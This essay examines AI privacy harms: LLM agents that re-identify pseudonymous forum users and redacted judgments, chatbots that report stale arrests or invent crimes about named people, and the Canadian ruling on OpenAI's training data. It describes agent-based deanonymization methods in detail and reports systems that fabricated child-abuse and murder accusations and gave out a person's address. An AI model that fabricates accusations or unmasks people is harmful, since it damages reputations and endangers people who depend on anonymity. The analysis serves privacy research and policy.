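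Their program first indexes every phrase of up to eight words in the original collection and lists the judgments that contain it. Most long phrases occur in only one judgment, including 93% of the eight-word phrases. For each redacted judgment, the program looks up the shortest phrases that match a single original, and a language model rewords them. In the invented ruling, "hayloft with a marine flare" might become "farm building with an incendiary device". The program then checks the new text and repeats the process until it finds no more such phrases or the model repeatedly fails to find an alternative.

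Common phrases can still identify a judgment if only one judgment contains all of them, so a stricter version checks combinations of up to three phrases. The table compares both versions with having the same model rewrite the whole text. Similarity is a computer's estimate of how much of the meaning is preserved, where 1 means all of it.

| Method | Single phrases still linkable | Still linkable when combinations count | Similarity to the redacted text |
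| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rewriting | 59.7% | 69.5% | 0.974 |
| Rewording single phrases | 0.1% | 43.2% | 0.987 |
| Rewording combinations too | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.959 |

The stricter version takes about 53 seconds per judgment on one graphics processor, compared with 16 for the simpler one, but a court could easily manage either. The loss of accuracy is a bigger concern. The similarity score of 0.959 doesn't measure whether a judgment still states the law and the facts correctly. For example, changing "a marine flare" to "an incendiary device" could remove a detail that matters in deciding whether the vet planned the fire. On Wikipedia biographies, where the distinctive phrases were more often names and specific terms, the stricter version's similarity fell to 0.733.

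The defense also fails against software that compares meanings instead of exact words, which still ranked the correct original first for the vast majority of the reworded texts. Preventing this in the court cases would have required deleting about half the words, leaving the judgments barely readable. Lison and Anderson consider this attack less pressing because it requires the full original documents. But the successful attack in the Swiss study also searched by meaning and needed only newspaper articles, so rewording the rulings would probably have done little to stop it.

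## Identifying the authors of pseudonymous forum posts

People on support forums describe illness, abuse, debt or addiction in detail, and they anonymize themselves by posting under made-up usernames. Language models have made it cheap to search for the person behind a username, and the search often succeeds when that person has written a lot about their job and interests. Nobody knows how often it would succeed for someone who posts about a stillbirth and is careful not to reveal who they are.

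### What a pseudonym is for

Suppose Nora Veldt posts as "greyheron" on a forum for bereaved parents:

> It's been sixteen years this spring, and I still drive the long way round to avoid the hospital. If you're in a custody fight, get your own copy of your psychiatric records first. His lawyer read mine aloud. The ward had a kiln, which is how I ended up selling mugs at the Saturday market.

Nora wants strangers to read this, since another parent may find it through a search engine years later. She also expects nobody to try to identify her, and many forums forbid members from trying. In Nissenbaum's terms, the transmission principle is mutual help under a pseudonym.

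Nora's post fits Brown and colleagues' rule, that developers should train only on text meant for the public, better than a court opinion does, because she wrote it about herself and chose to publish it. But she assumed readers couldn't identify her, so her choice is little evidence of what she would have published if they could.

A developer who scrapes the forum changes who receives the post and why. Licensing also changes the terms, because the platform now sells what members gave one another for free. According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year to license its users' posts, and the users get none of it. Some uses of the posts would still suit the forum's purpose. A chatbot trained on many such posts might tell another parent to get her records early, and Nora would probably be glad. But she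 wouldn't want it to tell a customer at the market who greyheron is.

### Guessing facts about the writer

Research on this risk began with inferring personal attributes, a simpler task than naming the writer. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could infer eight attributes, including age, location, income and relationship status, from what people had written on Reddit. In one example, GPT-4 inferred that a commuter who complained about waiting for a "hook turn" was in Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver.

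Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labeling them by hand. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). The researchers estimate that the models cost about 1/100 as much as human labelers and took about 1/240 of the time.

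These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, since nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true. The researchers took comments only from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and scored only the labels they were fairly sure of. Still, GPT-4 had less information than the labelers, who could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the harder cases.

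A few personal attributes together can identify someone almost as well as a name. Staab and colleagues cite earlier work showing that location, gender and date of birth are enough to single out half of the US population. Each new post can reveal more. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that a system given more of a user's activity inferred more attributes, which increased the risk of identification.

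### From a profile to a name

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify forum users from their posts. So that they could check the results, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarized each user's posts, removing the user's name, usernames and links but keeping details such as institutions, interests and the names of colleagues. The agent then searched the web for the person.

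The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, a recall of 67%. It gave 25 wrong names and declined to answer for nearly all the others, so 90% of its answers were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The same team also tested matching on a larger scale, without web search. They looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Models summarized the profiles, narrowed the accounts to a shortlist, picked the most likely match and gave it a confidence rating. The researchers could then discard matches with lower ratings until 99% of the rest were correct. At that accuracy, the models found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older method.

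The older method was at a disadvantage because Lermen and colleagues had to adapt it from film ratings to lists of employers, cities and skills. The shortlisting step alone, which found 4.4%, may be a fairer comparison. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a model reason about the shortlist.

Two further experiments split each Reddit user's posts into two profiles and tested whether the profiles could be matched. The table gives recall for all three matching tasks.

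| Task | Older method, 99% precision | Language models, 99% precision | Language models, 90% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Reddit posts in different film forums | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Earlier and later posts by one Reddit user | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

In the film experiment, the models were given only people's opinions of films, and most users had discussed very few of the same films in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more. The experiment comparing earlier and later posts used everything people wrote, with a year between the two profiles. Its result matters to anyone who abandons an account to escape a harasser and starts again under a new username.

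The web-searching agent also did worse on Reddit than on Hacker News. It identified 13 of 25 academics whose usernames had originally contained their real names, and gave five wrong names. It identified nine of 36 people who had posted a LinkedIn link to get their résumés reviewed, and gave one wrong name. Lermen and colleagues think the second group was harder to identify because many of its members wrote only generic comments about software jobs.

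### Does obscurity still protect anyone?

Lermen and colleagues conclude that the practical obscurity of pseudonymous users "no longer holds". They are right about the effort, since a search that might have taken an investigator hours now costs a few dollars, but whether the search succeeds depends on the person being sought.

In the tests that linked an account to a real person, nearly everyone had already revealed their identity somewhere, and people who do that probably share more about themselves in general. The researchers acknowledge this and accept that their recall may be too high for ordinary pseudonymous users. They didn't select the Reddit users in the two splitting experiments for having revealed their identity, but two halves of one account are probably more alike than two accounts that someone keeps separate. Hacker News accounts are also unusually easy to match to LinkedIn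 profiles, because Hacker News users talk about work and LinkedIn lists where people work. Nora's posts about grief have little in common with any professional profile.

Of the people the web-searching agent tried to name, only the scientists Anthropic had interviewed about their use of AI hadn't already made their identities public. The agent seems to have identified nine of the 33 scientists whose transcripts the researchers tried. But the researchers had to judge the matches themselves, and scientists who describe their research give obvious clues to their publications.

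Lermen and colleagues argue that even if recall is lower in real life, wrong guesses shouldn't become more common. That may be true of the rate of wrong guesses, but precision also depends on how many of the people searched for have an account on the forum. Suppose a tenant-screening company takes 10,000 applicants and tries to match each to an account on a forum for recovering addicts. Its software finds the right account for half of those who have one. It also picks a wrong account for 2% of applicants, whether or not they have an account themselves.

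| Applicants with an account | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 71% |
| 100 | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| 10 | 5 | 200 | 2% |

The software is equally good in every row. But if 1% of applicants use the forum, four out of five of the people the software flags are matched to a stranger's account, and most of them have never posted there. In general, precision is πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F), where π is the share of people who have an account, R and W are the shares of account holders the software matches correctly and incorrectly, and F is the share of everyone else it matches to an account.

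The company could respond by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one Reddit user in 10,000 had a match, their models could still find about 9% of those who did, at 90% precision. The evidence for this estimate is weak. To reach that precision, the models could wrongly match at most about one in a million of the people who have no match, but the experiment included only 5,000 such people. Even if the models made no mistakes on them, the true error rate could be as high as one in 1,700, which would put precision under 2%.

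Low base rates protect people much better from mass searches than from someone who knows them. If Paul Veldt wants to find his ex-wife's posts, he may already know that she uses the forum, and he can check a proposed match against 16 years of shared history. Lermen and colleagues list abuse survivors among the people who depend most on anonymity, and an abuser usually has this kind of knowledge.

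### What training adds to search

Lermen and colleagues can't tell how much their models relied on information about people from the training data. They suspect that most training corpora include Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn profiles. They found that models did better when allowed to reason for longer, which they take as evidence that memorization alone doesn't explain the results.

Newer work weakens that last argument. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web search or a list of candidates. For Reddit accounts about which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had learned little, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. Longer reasoning can evidently help a model recall something it has barely learned.

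In their main Reddit test, Fable 5.2 named the username behind 31% of 1,258 recent comments without any search. All of the comments were newer than its training data, so it must have learned to recognize the writers from older posts or from what others had written about them. Accuracy was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, 13% for those with 1 to 50 posts, and 2% for those with none. Accuracy also ranged from 79% in a forum on the programming language C++ to 13% in one on anthropology.

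These results are less alarming than they look for most people who use support forums, because the model gave usernames, not legal names, and did best on people who posted often in the forum where the comment appeared. The results don't show whether it could connect a programmer's posts about C++ with the same person's throwaway post about debt. But they are bad news for a support forum's most active members, who may have answered newcomers' questions every day for years.

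Search can find people the model has never learned about, including someone like Nora, who posts twice a year. It can also supply a real name, for example from a market's list of stallholders. Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes linked clues to a real person during harmless tasks, even when nobody had asked them to identify anyone.

As with the court opinion, taking down Nora's posts would help against search but not against models already trained on them. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms restrict bulk downloads of users' posts. This would make large-scale matching harder, but it conflicts with platforms' business of licensing posts in bulk. No published experiment seems to have tested the same pseudonymous accounts with and without web search, so nobody knows how much of the danger would remain if developers stopped training on forums.

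### Rewriting posts to hide the writer

Most anonymization software looks for names, dates and places, and a careful forum post contains few of them. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments they studied through a commercial tool that removed every location it could detect, and GPT-4 still inferred about 55% of the locations, down from 86%. Across the attributes they tested, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points when the writer had stated the fact outright, but by only 14 when a reader had to infer it. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a newer comparison of such tools, reports that those built on language models balance privacy and usefulness better but cost more to run, and that even the best tools are far from perfect.

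Asking a chatbot to reword a post helps somewhat. When Desai and colleagues had one model paraphrase texts to disguise the author's style, another model's success at naming Reddit users fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. *Beyond PII* (2025) tested rewrites of short comments and found that ChatGPT's versions prevented a personal attribute from being inferred half the time. Rewording did little unless it changed the detail that gave the writer away. For Nora, that detail is probably the kiln, and she might not think of it as a risk.

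Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried to find such details automatically. Their system, AURA, first uses a model with web search to work out which facts could identify the person. It then replaces those passages with vaguer ones and keeps the version that reveals least. They tested it on 53 interview transcripts that an agent had already linked to likely interviewees. The table shows how many rewritten transcripts three AI agents could still identify, and how much useful detail was left.

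| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Useful detail kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing names and similar identifiers | 26–40 | 96% |
| Earlier rewriting system | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, with identifying facts chosen for each transcript | 0–7 | 69–76% |
| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

"Useful detail" here means that a reader can still connect a fact about the speaker with something the speaker said. AURA kept about 95% or more of what people said, so most of the loss was in who they were. A similar rewrite of Nora's post might read:

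> It has been many years, and I still avoid the hospital. If you're in a custody fight, get your own copy of your medical records first, because the other side may use them. I took up a craft while I was recovering, and now I earn a little from it.

The advice is still there, but the 16 years, the lawyer reading aloud and the kiln are gone, and those details would have convinced a newly bereaved parent that greyheron had been through it. A researcher who wants to know what patients worry about could do without them more easily than a support forum could.

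The interviews are also an easier case than a forum in one respect, because AURA could read everything a person had said and then decide what to hide. Nora has written her posts over many years. A tool that checks only today's post might let her mention the Saturday market because it hasn't read the 2014 post in which she named the town.

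## Arrest and conviction reports: outdated and invented accusations

Nora Veldt could choose what to post about herself, but Owen Brandl, the fictional pharmacy worker from Mill Creek, had no say in the stories that 200 websites ran about his arrest. Those stories were accurate when they appeared, but the prosecutor dropped the case four months later, so a chatbot that repeats them now misleads anyone who asks about him. Chatbots have also generated false accusations against people the police never arrested, and complaints about such answers have had little success so far.

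### Why the arrest outlives the dismissal

Police departments announce arrests, and a newspaper can publish a story within minutes, but hardly anyone announces a dismissal. A reporter following up on Brandl would have to keep checking the docket for months, which is a lot of work for a case about a $1,900 theft.

Even a model that had memorized the docket entry might fail to use it, because little in the text connects the entry to the news story. The entry is titled "State v. Brandl" and doesn't include his first name, his town or the pharmacy.

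American law offers people like Brandl a remedy called expungement, which takes a case off the public record, either by a judge's order or, in a growing number of states, automatically after a set time. Some states destroy the file, while others only seal it, so police and prosecutors can still read it. In many states the person may then lawfully tell an employer that the arrest never happened. But *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Prescott and Starr, 2020) found that only 6.5% of eligible people in Michigan had a conviction expunged within five years of qualifying.

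An expungement order binds courts and agencies, but usually not newspapers. In *Martin v. Hearst Corporation* (2015), a Connecticut woman asked local news outlets to take down reports of her arrest on drug charges because the state had dropped the case and erased the record. Connecticut law let her swear under oath that she had never been arrested. The outlets refused, and she sued them for libel. A federal appeals court ruled against her because the law could change her legal status but couldn't make accurate reports of the arrest false.

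Some newspapers now remove or update old crime stories on request, as the *Boston Globe* has done since 2021. But Brandl would have to persuade 200 websites to do this, and the changes would not affect a model already trained on the stories.

Expungement can make a chatbot's answer worse if the chatbot searches the web. The order removes the docket entry, which showed how the case ended, but leaves the 200 stories about the arrest online. The chatbot then finds an arrest with no outcome, and a landlord who reads its answer may well assume the person was guilty.

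### The European duty to show how a case ended

European law places more responsibility on whoever helps people find the old story. *GC and Others* (Case C-136/17), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2019, concerned four people in France who wanted Google to remove links from the search results for their names.

Two of them had been in the news over criminal proceedings. BH was one of several politicians and businessmen whom investigators questioned about the funding of the Parti républicain, in an inquiry that opened in 1995. The proceedings against him ended with a discharge in 2010, but most of the articles he objected to dated from the start of the inquiry and so didn't mention the discharge. ED had been sentenced to seven years in prison for sexual assaults on children, and objected to two newspaper reports of the hearing, one of which included intimate details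 about him. Of the other two, one objected to a satirical montage about a local politician, and the other to an article that named a former spokesman for the Church of Scientology.

Google refused all four requests, and the French data protection authority closed the requesters' complaints. The requesters then went to France's highest administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law.

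The Court rejected Google's argument that the restrictions on sensitive data shouldn't apply to a search engine, but it limited what a search engine has to do. Google is responsible only for showing links to other people's pages when someone searches for a name, not for the contents of those pages, and its duties begin when the person concerned makes a request.

The Court also held that reports of an investigation or trial are criminal-offense data even if the offense is never proved. Accurate data that was lawful to process at first can become unlawful to process once it is no longer relevant. When someone objects to a report from an earlier stage of a case, the search engine must therefore weigh the seriousness of the offense, the outcome, the time that has passed, the person's role in public life, the public's current interest and the consequences for the person. It may keep the link only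 if doing so is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information.

Even if a link passes this test, the search engine must arrange the results so that the overall picture reflects the person's current legal position, at the latest when the person makes the request. In particular, it must list pages about that position first. Someone who searched for BH would then see the discharge before the investigation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *The prohibition on processing certain categories of sensitive personal data* (2019), notes that the Court only interprets EU law in such cases and leaves the national court to decide the disputes themselves.

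The duty is a sensible compromise because it leaves the historical record intact while correcting the impression that record gives. But it works only if somebody has published the outcome. If no page reports Brandl's dismissal, a search engine has nothing to put first, and his only remedy is to have the links removed.

### Could a trained model meet the same duty?

The Court ruled on search engines, and whether its reasoning also covers AI training is a separate legal question. But a developer who wanted to meet the duty would face a practical problem.

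A search engine keeps a separate entry for each page, so Google can drop a story from the results for "Owen Brandl" and still show it to someone who searches for "Mill Creek pharmacy theft". A model has no such entries, because what it learned from the story is spread across weights that also affect its other answers. Retraining the model without the 200 stories would work, but no developer would do that for every request. Unlearning takes less computation, but in the Hubble experiments it also damaged what the models had learned about other people.

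A developer could instead train the model further on text about the dismissal. This is the closest equivalent to moving a page up the list, since it makes the model more likely to mention the dismissal when the arrest comes up. But the effect may depend on how a user brings up the arrest. The model might mention the dismissal when asked whether Brandl stole from his employer, and omit it when asked for examples of theft by pharmacy staff.

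The duty concerns what the user sees, so the developer may not need to change the model's weights. Before mentioning a criminal accusation, a chatbot could look up how the case ended. A search engine can only reorder pages that other people wrote, but a chatbot could do better by reporting the arrest and the dismissal in the same sentence.

That would work for BH if the chatbot could find a record of his discharge. It fails for Brandl after an expungement, because there is no record left to find. Courts could send developers a list of expunged cases, but the list would identify the people expungement is meant to protect. A simpler rule would be for a chatbot not to mention a private person's old arrest unless it can confirm a conviction. This would hide some true accusations that courts never resolved. That seems acceptable for minor offenses like the one in Brandl's case, but it would be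 harder to defend for a man whom several women had accused of assault.

### How a court reporter became the culprit

Martin Bernklau reported on criminal trials in Tübingen, Germany, for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it would describe his articles. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, the chatbot described him as a convicted child abuser who had escaped from a psychiatric hospital and, as an undertaker, exploited grieving women. It called it "unfortunate" that someone with such a past had a family. It also gave his real address, his phone number and directions to his home.

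Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), written by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne, attributes the error to associations in the training data. An invented article by an invented reporter shows how this could happen:

> By Jonas Merk. The 46-year-old baker admitted in court on Tuesday that he had set fire to a rival's shop. The judge will sentence him on Friday.

German newspapers often withhold defendants' full names to protect their privacy, so the only full name in this article is the reporter's. Training on the article makes words about arson and prison a little more probable after "Jonas Merk". Models also learn that "By" introduces the writer, but the question "Who is Jonas Merk?" doesn't include that clue. If Merk has written hundreds of court reports and few people have written about him, the most probable answer may describe him as a criminal. Withholding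 the baker's full name may have made this error more likely.

Copilot's answers fit this explanation. In a television report transcribed by alugha, Bernklau reads out several of them, including one that describes a 54-year-old man on trial for child abuse and another that describes a 37-year-old drug addict who had escaped and taken a hostage. Copilot seems to have attached the details of several defendants to a single name.

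Still, nobody has tested the explanation. Thorne only presumes that Bernklau's articles were in the training data. Copilot can also search the web, so it may have misread articles it had just retrieved. In that case, removing them from the training data would not have helped. The links it showed don't settle the question, because most of them, including one to a video about the Nuremberg trials, had nothing to do with him.

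Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors declined to act because no real person had written the accusations. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the Bavarian data protection authority then contacted Microsoft. The accusations disappeared but returned a few days later.

By late September 2024, Copilot was telling users that the accusations were false. Thorne reports that Microsoft had engineered this response. The Decoder's earlier test suggests that press coverage also helped, because both Copilot and Perplexity, a chatbot that Microsoft doesn't run, based their answers on a broadcaster's story about the affair. Few people can count on a national broadcaster to take up their case. Because of the correction, anyone who asks about Bernklau now also learns that a chatbot once called him a child molester.

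### The murders in Trondheim

Bernklau had written about the crimes, but Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, had no known connection to the crime ChatGPT attributed to him when he asked it who he was. noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, quotes the answer in a complaint to the Norwegian data protection authority. According to ChatGPT, two boys aged 7 and 10 had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and Holmen, their father, had received a 21-year prison sentence for murdering them and trying to murder his third son.

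Holmen has never faced a criminal charge, but he does come from Trondheim and has three sons. The complaint calls their age gap "eerily similar" to the one in the story.

The true details suggest that ChatGPT had some information about him, but nobody has shown where it came from. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing linking his name to a murder. Holmen had already asked ChatGPT about his brother in the same chat, and noyb hasn't published the whole conversation, so something he typed earlier could have influenced the answer. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was switched off. It also says that other accounts could produce the same story, but it hasn't released evidence of this. The Decoder tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots and couldn't reproduce the story.

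Coincidence is another possibility. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so it is an obvious guess for someone with a Norwegian name, and 21 years is the ordinary maximum sentence there, so it is an obvious guess for a double murder. Three sons would be harder to guess. But many people ask chatbots about themselves, and someone whose invented biography happens to match his family is much more likely to complain to a privacy group than someone whose biography is obviously wrong. Without the full chat, there is no good way to choose between these explanations.

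Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. The story stopped appearing after OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to web search, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have corrected anything in the model, and noyb suspects that whatever produced the story is still there. In an earlier dispute over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it couldn't correct such a fact and could only block certain prompts.

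noyb bases its complaint on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data. It wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate answers about Holmen, and it suggests a fine. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but noyb argues that a disclaimer can't remove a legal duty. That argument seems right as far as it goes. The harder question is what counts as a reasonable step when nobody knows why the model produced the story.

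noyb filed the complaint in March 2025 against OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish office had no real control over the model and that Norway should therefore handle the case. The Irish regulator has nevertheless taken the lead. On noyb's case page, which lists the complaint as pending 20 months after filing, the last entry dates from June 2025.

### Defamation suits over invented crimes

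Most people who have gone to court over such accusations have sued for defamation, and most were already well known. The table shows four cases in the United States and Canada.

| Plaintiff | What the AI system stated | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Walters, radio host | Faced a lawsuit for embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Robby Starbuck, activist | Committed sexual assaults and had a criminal record | Judge let the case proceed in July 2026 |
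| James Keene, author | Was serving a life sentence for murder | Judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026 |
| Ashley MacIsaac, musician | Had convictions for sexual offenses | Dropped the suit in July 2026 |

*Walters v. OpenAI* began when a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters wasn't involved in the suit at all. (Thorne's article on Bernklau wrongly reports that Walters won.)

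A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, as Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that releasing a product known to invent facts was negligent in itself, but the judge replied that this standard would make developers liable for every error, however careful they were. Third, Walters admitted that he suffered no actual damage.

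The ruling is a poor guide to what would happen to Brandl or to the landlord's other applicant. Riehl was a skeptical journalist who sat on the foundation's board, while a landlord may know nothing about the applicant and have no reason to check. An ordinary plaintiff would find the judge's view of negligence harder to overcome. She faulted Walters for offering no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done in OpenAI's place, and Goldman points out that a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets that standard itself.

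Starbuck's case against Google differs mainly in how often he warned the company. According to his complaint, as summarized in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), he first reported false statements in December 2023. A Google employee tried to help, then told him she had failed and resigned. He wrote to the company's lawyers twice in summer 2025. Between August and October 2025, Google's AI products still produced 22 statements that he says are false, including that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment.

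The warnings matter because an American public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A developer can hardly know about a sentence before its model generates it, but after two years of complaints it can't easily claim it was unaware of the problem. Google could reply that a warning about one invented crime doesn't let it predict what the model will invent next, and Judge Adams noted that she hadn't seen which statements the 2025 letters identified.

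The judge let the whole case proceed, but that is little indication of who will win, because at this stage a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers only whether success is possible. One of those allegations is that false statements about Starbuck reached 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from Google's own AI. Google objects that Starbuck can't rely on the AI's output for this figure while suing over its fabrications. That is a fair point, although Starbuck also says that two people approached him about accusations they had seen.

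Keene's case shows that web search doesn't reliably prevent such errors. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his claim that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that he was serving life without parole "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article didn't contain that claim. One summary from June 2026 placed him in Butner, North Carolina, where Larry Hall is serving a life sentence. Keene is known for befriending Hall in prison to help the FBI. If the allegation is accurate, the likely cause is the same kind of confusion as in Bernklau's case, where a man's name appears in many texts about someone else's crimes. Keene says false statements continued into late September 2026, long after he complained.

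European courts may be more receptive. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that a Munich court found that AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google is contesting the decision.

### Lost work and lost housing

An old arrest can keep someone from getting a job even if it never led to a conviction. For *The Edge of Stigma* (2014), Uggen and colleagues sent matched pairs of young men to apply for 300 entry-level jobs. One man in each pair reported an arrest for disorderly conduct that hadn't led to a conviction, and employers called those men back about 4 percentage points less often. The effect is modest, but the offense was minor and the applicants could tell employers how the case had ended. A landlord who learns of Brandl's arrest from a chatbot may not find out how the case ended.

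A false match can also lead a business to refuse someone service. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit bureau, had compared only first and last names. The Supreme Court let 1,853 people seek damages because TransUnion had sent their false alerts to businesses, but it rejected the claims of 6,332 others with the same kind of alert in their files because no business had received theirs.

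Most of the known chatbot cases resemble the second group. Holmen's complaint says the story could have harmed him if it had spread in his community, but does not say that it harmed him. Walters conceded that he had lost nothing. Reports on Bernklau describe distress and a serious risk to his safety, but no lost work.

MacIsaac has the clearest evidence of actual harm. Canadian newspapers reported in December 2025 that a First Nation near Halifax had canceled his concert after seeing a Google AI summary that called him a sex offender, and had later apologized to him. The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) lists the invented convictions, which included sexual assault and luring a child over the internet. He sued Google for $1.5 million but dropped the suit on July 29 (Powless, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation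 lawsuit*, 2026), so no court ruled on his claim. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* discusses a similar allegation by Wolf River Electric, an American solar company that says it lost business relationships after people saw a false statement about it on Google.

No published case appears to document a landlord or employer rejecting an ordinary applicant because a chatbot repeated an old arrest or invented a new one. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because ordinary applicants usually aren't told why they were rejected. The people who have sued mostly had public careers, and they found out by looking themselves up or because someone asked them about the accusation.

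Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a screening company's report must say so and name the company. The applicant can then get a copy of the report and dispute any errors. A landlord who types a name into a general-purpose chatbot probably doesn't have that duty. Even if Brandl suspected what had happened and asked the same chatbot about himself, it might give him a different answer than it gave the landlord.

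## The Canadian ruling on ChatGPT's training data

When someone like Owen Brandl complains about what a chatbot wrote about him, the complaint rarely settles whether the developer was allowed to take the news stories. Four Canadian privacy regulators took up that question after a complaint about ChatGPT in April 2023. They published their findings on May 6, 2026, in *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia and its federal, Albertan and Quebec counterparts. All four found that OpenAI had broken privacy law in training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI has since fixed the problem.

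The federal commissioner enforces PIPEDA, Canada's privacy law for private companies, and can only make recommendations. The three provincial regulators can issue orders under their own laws. The regulators interviewed OpenAI's employees, collected written statements and tested ChatGPT themselves, but OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security and confidentiality. Most of what the regulators know about the training data and the safeguards therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

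### What OpenAI collected

More than 99% of the pretraining data came from publicly accessible websites, and the rest came from licensed sources such as news publishers, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). OpenAI took some of the web data from existing collections such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia, and gathered the rest with its own crawler, GPTBot. For fine-tuning, OpenAI also used a sample of people's chats with ChatGPT and conversations written by its human trainers.

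Website owners can block GPTBot, but OpenAI launched it under that name only in August 2023, after collecting most of the data for both models. OpenAI removed duplicates, pirated text and some harmful content. For GPT-4 it also removed sites that exist to compile personal details, such as checkpeople.com. It didn't exclude social media or websites for children, and the regulators concluded that discussion forums were probably included too.

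OpenAI argued that the personal information in this data was incidental because it wanted examples of language, not facts about private people. It pointed out that the text had no index of names and that training converts words into numbers. The regulators accepted that OpenAI wasn't targeting individuals but rejected the claim that the collection was incidental. They reasoned that trillions of words of largely unfiltered web text must have included a great deal about people's health, politics and children.

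The regulators also accepted that building a chatbot is an appropriate purpose, and that a model needs some personal information to learn how such information fits into a sentence. But they found it inappropriate to collect as much as OpenAI had with so few safeguards. OpenAI replied that no less intrusive method would have produced an equally capable model. The regulators disagreed, reasoning that a less intrusive method "would have been available" because OpenAI had recently built a filter that masks personal details before training.

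That inference is weak, because a tool that OpenAI built years later doesn't prove that it could have built one as good, at a similar cost, before it trained GPT-3.5. The regulators had better evidence in the sources that OpenAI kept in its training data. If it could remove people-search sites for GPT-4, it could also have removed some forums where people discuss their illnesses, although it argued that models need to learn from informal conversation.

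### Why implied consent failed

Canadian privacy law generally requires consent, but federal law lets a company infer it when the information isn't sensitive and people would reasonably expect the use. OpenAI relied on this implied consent for everything it scraped. It cited an Alberta court's ruling on Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that scraped photographs from the web. The judge wrote that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index what they post.

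The regulators replied that such people may expect less privacy but still keep some. A search engine leads readers to an existing page, while ChatGPT produced new text, some of it false. Hardly anyone had heard of such a product when OpenAI collected the data. Some of the posts were decades old. Many described someone other than the writer, and that person might not have known the post existed.

This last point matters most for sensitive public records. OpenAI argued that it could assume anything openly accessible had been lawfully published. But lawful publication isn't consent, and Nora Veldt's statement about her depression reached the web without her posting anything. The regulators also said that news reports of past or suspected offenses could be a source of sensitive information in the licensed data. An arrest story like Brandl's would be an example.

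### Publicly accessible and "publicly available"

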